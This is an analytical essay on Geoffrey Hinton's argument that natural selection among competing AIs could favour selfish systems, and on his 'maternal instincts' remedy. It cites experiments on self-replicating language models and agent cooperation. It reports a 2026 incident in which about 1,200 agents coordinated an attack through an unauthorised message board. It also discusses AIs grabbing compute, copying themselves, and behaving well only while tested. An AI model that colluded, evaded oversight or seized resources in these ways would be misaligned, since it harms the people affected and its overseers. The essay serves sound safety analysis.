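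These results are evidence that imitation can spread selfish behaviour even when it makes the whole population poorer. But in this model, people select the assistants and ask them to be selfish. A selfish assistant gets more for its user, so the experiment doesn't show an AI developing interests of its own. The simulated users care only about payoffs, whereas real users might stay with an assistant out of habit or because they dislike how another behaves. If population size matters as much as the table suggests, a contest between four superintelligences might go better than one between thousands of agents.

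Rules can change which agents succeed. *CoopEval* (2026) tested several language models in similar games with mechanisms that support cooperation. When agents could make contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, which occasionally defected, lost population share under the replicator equation. In one simulated population, Qwen-30B came second when all the models were equally common but second to last once the more successful models had spread. But rival superintelligences might have nobody to enforce their contracts.

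The best-documented case of large numbers of AI agents acting together outside the laboratory is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating it. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board, although they were supposed to be working separately.

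The agents collaborated rather than competed. This fits the suggestion that AIs from one developer might act as a group, and it shows that such a group can be dangerous without any rivalry inside it. It is weaker evidence about what rivals would do, because one agent's success presumably took nothing from the others. The agents had little reason to fight, but they would have one if they were competing for a limited number of data centers.

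### Copying themselves and getting compute

AIs would need to copy themselves or obtain compute on their own to compete without people choosing between them. Copying is easier, since an agent with access to the file that holds its connection strengths can copy the file and start a new instance. *Self-Replicating Language Models* cites a 2024 experiment by Pan and colleagues that demonstrated this. Because exact copies don't evolve, the paper also tests ways of reproducing that allow mistakes.

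In its main experiment, 100 tiny language models ran in a sealed environment. Each wrote out a program that trained its offspring, and the offspring inherited any errors in the program. No person or scoring rule selected among the models, but those that copied themselves efficiently and accurately left more working descendants. Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%, mainly because of two mutations.

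This is natural selection among language models, though the original models had only about 27,000 connections each. It leaves out the step that matters most to Hinton, in which a system takes more compute, because every model had the same fixed budget.

An earlier version of the experiment favoured whichever models reproduced fastest. In one generation, a mutant that had nearly stopped training its offspring took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. An AI that grabbed compute faster than its rivals could fail in a similar way if it neglected something it needed to survive.

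The paper also tracked what happens to traits that selection ignores. One line of models carried 100 facts that had no effect on reproductive success. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions. Concern for people might fade in the same way if it made no difference to an AI's success, even without selection against it. That would support Hinton's complaint that companies are neglecting such concern. But the facts faded because of copying errors, which exact copying avoids.

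Current large models can write programs of this kind. When the researcher asked nine leading models for one, five produced a version whose offspring could also reproduce. The provider of another, Claude Opus 5.5, blocked the request. But the programs create tiny models that can do little except reproduce. A large model would need billions of tokens and days of computing time to teach its abilities to a successor, which is infeasible for now, according to the paper.

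The sealed environment also supplied all the machines, so the experiment did not test whether an AI could get them for itself. Today's large models need so much computing power that, according to the paper, their secret spread should be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change that.

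## Do Hinton's remedies answer his own argument?

Hinton has offered remedies for about as long as he has been warning people about AI. Since August 2025, his main one has been for developers to give AIs "maternal instincts" towards people. He seems to have aimed most of his remedies at the subgoal argument. Several would also weaken the selection argument, but in most cases only if somebody restrains the competition, which Hinton expects to continue.

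### More research, and agreement between rivals

His oldest remedy is more safety research. In 2023 he advised young researchers to compare how many people were improving AI with how many were trying to stop it getting out of control. According to the University of Toronto, he thought the first group was far larger, particularly at big technology companies. By January 2026 he estimated that 99% of AI research went into making systems smarter and 1% into making them safer, according to *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future*, a written summary of a lecture in Hobart. He wanted a more equal split. Philanthropists pay for most of the 1%, and Hinton has wanted governments to make the big companies do much more safety research.

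Competition makes it hard for any one company to shift resources to safety. Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, records Hinton's complaint that OpenAI began with an emphasis on safety and then put fewer and fewer resources into it. Suppose two rival companies each have 100 researchers, 99 of whom work on making AI smarter. If one company splits its researchers equally between that work and safety, it has 50 people making AI smarter against its rival's 99, and its safer AI may soon be the weaker one. If both companies make the change, neither loses ground to the other, so a rule that binds every company could survive competition that might defeat one company's good intentions.

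Hinton also wants rival states to cooperate. After he left Google in 2023, he said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that "we're all in the same boat" on the threat of AI taking over, as with nuclear war. According to Digital Watch, he told Thompson in July 2025 that collaboration between the US and China on training AIs not to want control would be the "thin end of a wedge". He gave Zhao a more detailed plan, in which each country would have a research institute with access to the country's smartest AI. The institutes would test ways of making an AI not want to take over, and share the ones that worked without revealing how their best AI was built. He thought China, some European countries, Singapore and South Korea might start, and that the US might join once Donald Trump was no longer president.

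This plan does not stop the race to build smarter AI. Hinton told Zhao that neither companies nor countries would cooperate on making AI smarter, because they all want the smartest one. Two governments can both fear an AI takeover and still each want the other to be the one that slows down.

Sharing techniques could still make AIs differ less in self-interest, and selection depends on those differences. Hinton thinks sharing is possible because making an AI not want control is "more or less independent" of making it smarter. If he is right, a considerate AI could be as intelligent as a selfish one. But it could still acquire compute more slowly. For example, an AI that refused to take machines from a hospital would end up with fewer machines than an equally smart AI that took them.

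### The assistant who wants no copies

At METR, Hinton described an assistant with no ego that never wants more copies of itself. This could work well while people decide which AIs to copy, since customers will copy a helpful assistant whether or not it wants to be copied. But it would work badly in his two-chatbots example, where the AIs get resources for themselves and selection would remove almost exactly this trait.

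He later gave up on the idea of a superintelligent assistant, though for a different reason, one that could apply even if the assistant had no rivals. He told Zhao it was "a hopeless view when AI is more intelligent than us", and in Hobart he said that such an assistant would soon realise that everything works better without the boss.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton proposed the replacement on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He wanted AIs that would protect people as a mother protects her baby, Fortune (2025) reported. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes him as saying that keeping AIs submissive is "not going to work." In 2023 he had hoped that people could keep AIs caring more about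 people than about themselves, but he now accepted that the AI would be in charge.

He doesn't claim to know how to build such an AI. When asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026). At a Toronto conference in 2026, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He was still making it in October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* pointed out that researchers have no reliable method for ensuring that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

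In the Romanes Lecture, Hinton doubted that people could keep competing AIs benevolent. A maternal instinct is a form of benevolence, so even if somebody finds a way to build one into AIs, Hinton needs some reason to expect it to last when other forms might not.

Hinton told Zhao that evolution put "a huge amount of work" into letting babies control their mothers, and that developers could build an AI mother the way evolution built human ones. But evolution also maintains the maternal instinct through kin selection, because children carry many of their mother's genes. People carry none of an AI's traits, so an AI that neglected them might lose nothing, and would keep the resources a caring rival spent on them. The same selection that preserves maternal care in mammals would therefore tend to remove it from competing AIs.

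Selection might even give AIs something like maternal instincts towards their closest relatives, which are their own copies and successors, rather than towards humans. In lecture slides from before Hinton's proposal, Hendrycks predicted that advanced AIs will be "egoistic+nepotistic".

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a point in Hinton's favour in a reply reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He wrote that, as a side effect of parental instincts, people and many other species also look after helpless creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. But this care usually demands little of the carer, and the instinct behind it still benefits the carer's own young. When such care reduces the carer's own reproduction, selection can act against it. For example, some birds whose nests cuckoos use have evolved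 to recognise the foreign eggs and throw them out.

### Would a caring AI stay caring?

Hinton's answer, which he gave to Zhao, is that a caring AI could change its code so that it no longer cared about people, "but it won't want to because it cares about us". He said most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off, because they know it would be bad for the baby. He repeated this at the Starmus festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026. A mother may wish she could sleep while her baby cries, but she doesn't wish to lose the instinct, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026).

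This resembles Omohundro's prediction that AIs will protect their goals, and it's a decent reason to think that care would survive deliberate self-modification, though an AI could still lose it by accident in retraining. More importantly, a caring AI's share of compute will shrink if a rival that neglects people acquires compute faster, even if the caring AI never cares any less. In terms of the Price equation, Hinton's answer brings the transmission term close to zero but leaves the selection term unchanged.

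Balogh has tried to build a kind of care that is hard to lose. In his simulated world, people get thirsty, and a small "child" network can either bring them water or continue a task that earns it a reward. A "mother" network first teaches the child to judge how acceptable each action is for the person affected. After the mother leaves, a veto excludes unacceptable actions whenever an acceptable one exists, and the child chooses among the rest according to its own reward. No reward, however large, can override the veto. When Balogh instead multiplied reward by a care score, a large enough reward could outweigh a low care score.

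The child can also keep learning, but it accepts an update only if it can still recover the required judgements afterwards. Protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The guarantees apply only to the small worlds that Balogh specified, and only while the veto and the update rule are protected.

One of Balogh's results also shows that testing a network only on the behaviour it was trained on can miss large errors. A mother network trained only on what the child currently did had an error of about one in a million on that behaviour, but between 13% and 27% over all possible situations and actions. He removed the discrepancy by also training it on actions the child hadn't chosen, which is possible in a tiny world but much harder in the real one.

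Balogh says he has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, as Hinton claims a caring AI would. His world also contains no rival without a veto. Such a rival could work on its task while the caring network fetched water, and could accept training that the caring network had to refuse.

### Could caring AIs hold off the others?

Another of Hinton's answers deals with competition more directly. He told Zhao that if one AI mother went rogue, the other AI mothers might keep her under control. In July 2025, a month before he introduced the maternal image, he told Thompson that benevolent AIs would have to control malevolent ones "because we won't be able to". He said much the same in a lecture at Queen's University, summarised in *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), and at the Toronto conference.

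In this scenario the caring AIs allocate compute and take it away from the selfish ones. Because they are superintelligent, they might be much better than people at telling which AIs are selfish. But they would need to be stronger than the selfish AIs, and Hinton did say that the most powerful AIs must be the benevolent ones. If extra compute makes an AI better at getting more, a group of caring AIs that starts well ahead could stay ahead, but this answer fails if the group starts behind.

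The AIs would also have to care about the same people, since mothers usually put their own children first. If an American company built an AI devoted to Americans and a Chinese company built one devoted to Chinese people, both AIs might care for their own people very well and still fight over data centers. Hinton made a similar objection to the usual idea of aligning AI with human values. He told Zhao that people's values conflict, so it is like drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. People's interests conflict too, and an AI that cared about everybody would still have to decide whose interests to put first.

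A defender of the maternal proposal could add that caring AIs would want resources too. Hinton didn't say this to Zhao, and it doesn't appear in the accounts of his 2026 talks, but it follows from his subgoal argument, because an AI that wants to protect people can do so better with more compute. A self-interested AI would then have no special reason to acquire more resources than a caring one.

The caring AI would still have to use some of its compute to look after people. Suppose both AIs could grow by 10% per period, but the caring one uses a tenth of its gains on people and grows by 9%. Its share of their combined compute would fall from half to a tenth after about 241 periods. If it used only a hundredth of its gains, this would take about 2,400 periods. If care takes this little compute, it might last long enough for other factors to determine the outcome. But a caring AI that collected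 compute this eagerly would also be taking control away from people, believing this was for their own good.

### Limiting the competition first

The maternal instinct would be safest if somebody limited the competition first. Hinton has proposed several ways to do this, but apparently not as a way to make maternal instincts last, so this combination is also a reconstruction. He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, BetaKit notes, although in his Toronto talk he treated more powerful AI as inevitable. In an interview with *The Atlantic* in September 2026, he wanted independent assessors to check advanced AIs before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. Companies could still get rich, he said, if they "develop in a direction that helps people", as quoted in Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*. That year he also called for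 "intelligent design of these beings" instead of design by economic competition, in remarks quoted by CEOInterviews.

A release test of this kind would help answer an objection in 21stCenTech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology “Motherly Instincts”*, which argues that companies in a race have no incentive to build in such instincts. They would have one if they couldn't sell an AI without them. But the assessors would need a test that an uncaring AI couldn't pass, and Hinton doubts that they would have one. In Tenerife he warned of a "Volkswagen effect", in which AIs notice they are being tested and behave better until the test is over.

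Tests before release also do little about later competition among the AIs that passed and any that escaped testing. If Boudry and Friederich are right about domestication, keeping control of copying and compute matters more than giving AIs any particular instinct.

Hinton's maternal proposal may make it harder for people to keep control over which AIs get compute. While people have that control, an AI that cares about them has an advantage, and selection helps preserve the maternal instinct. But Hinton wants people to think of themselves as the babies, and babies don't choose which mothers have more children. He would probably reply that people will lose control anyway once AIs are much smarter than they are. If so, the caring AIs need to hold most of the compute before that happens, because people could no longer reward them for caring afterwards.
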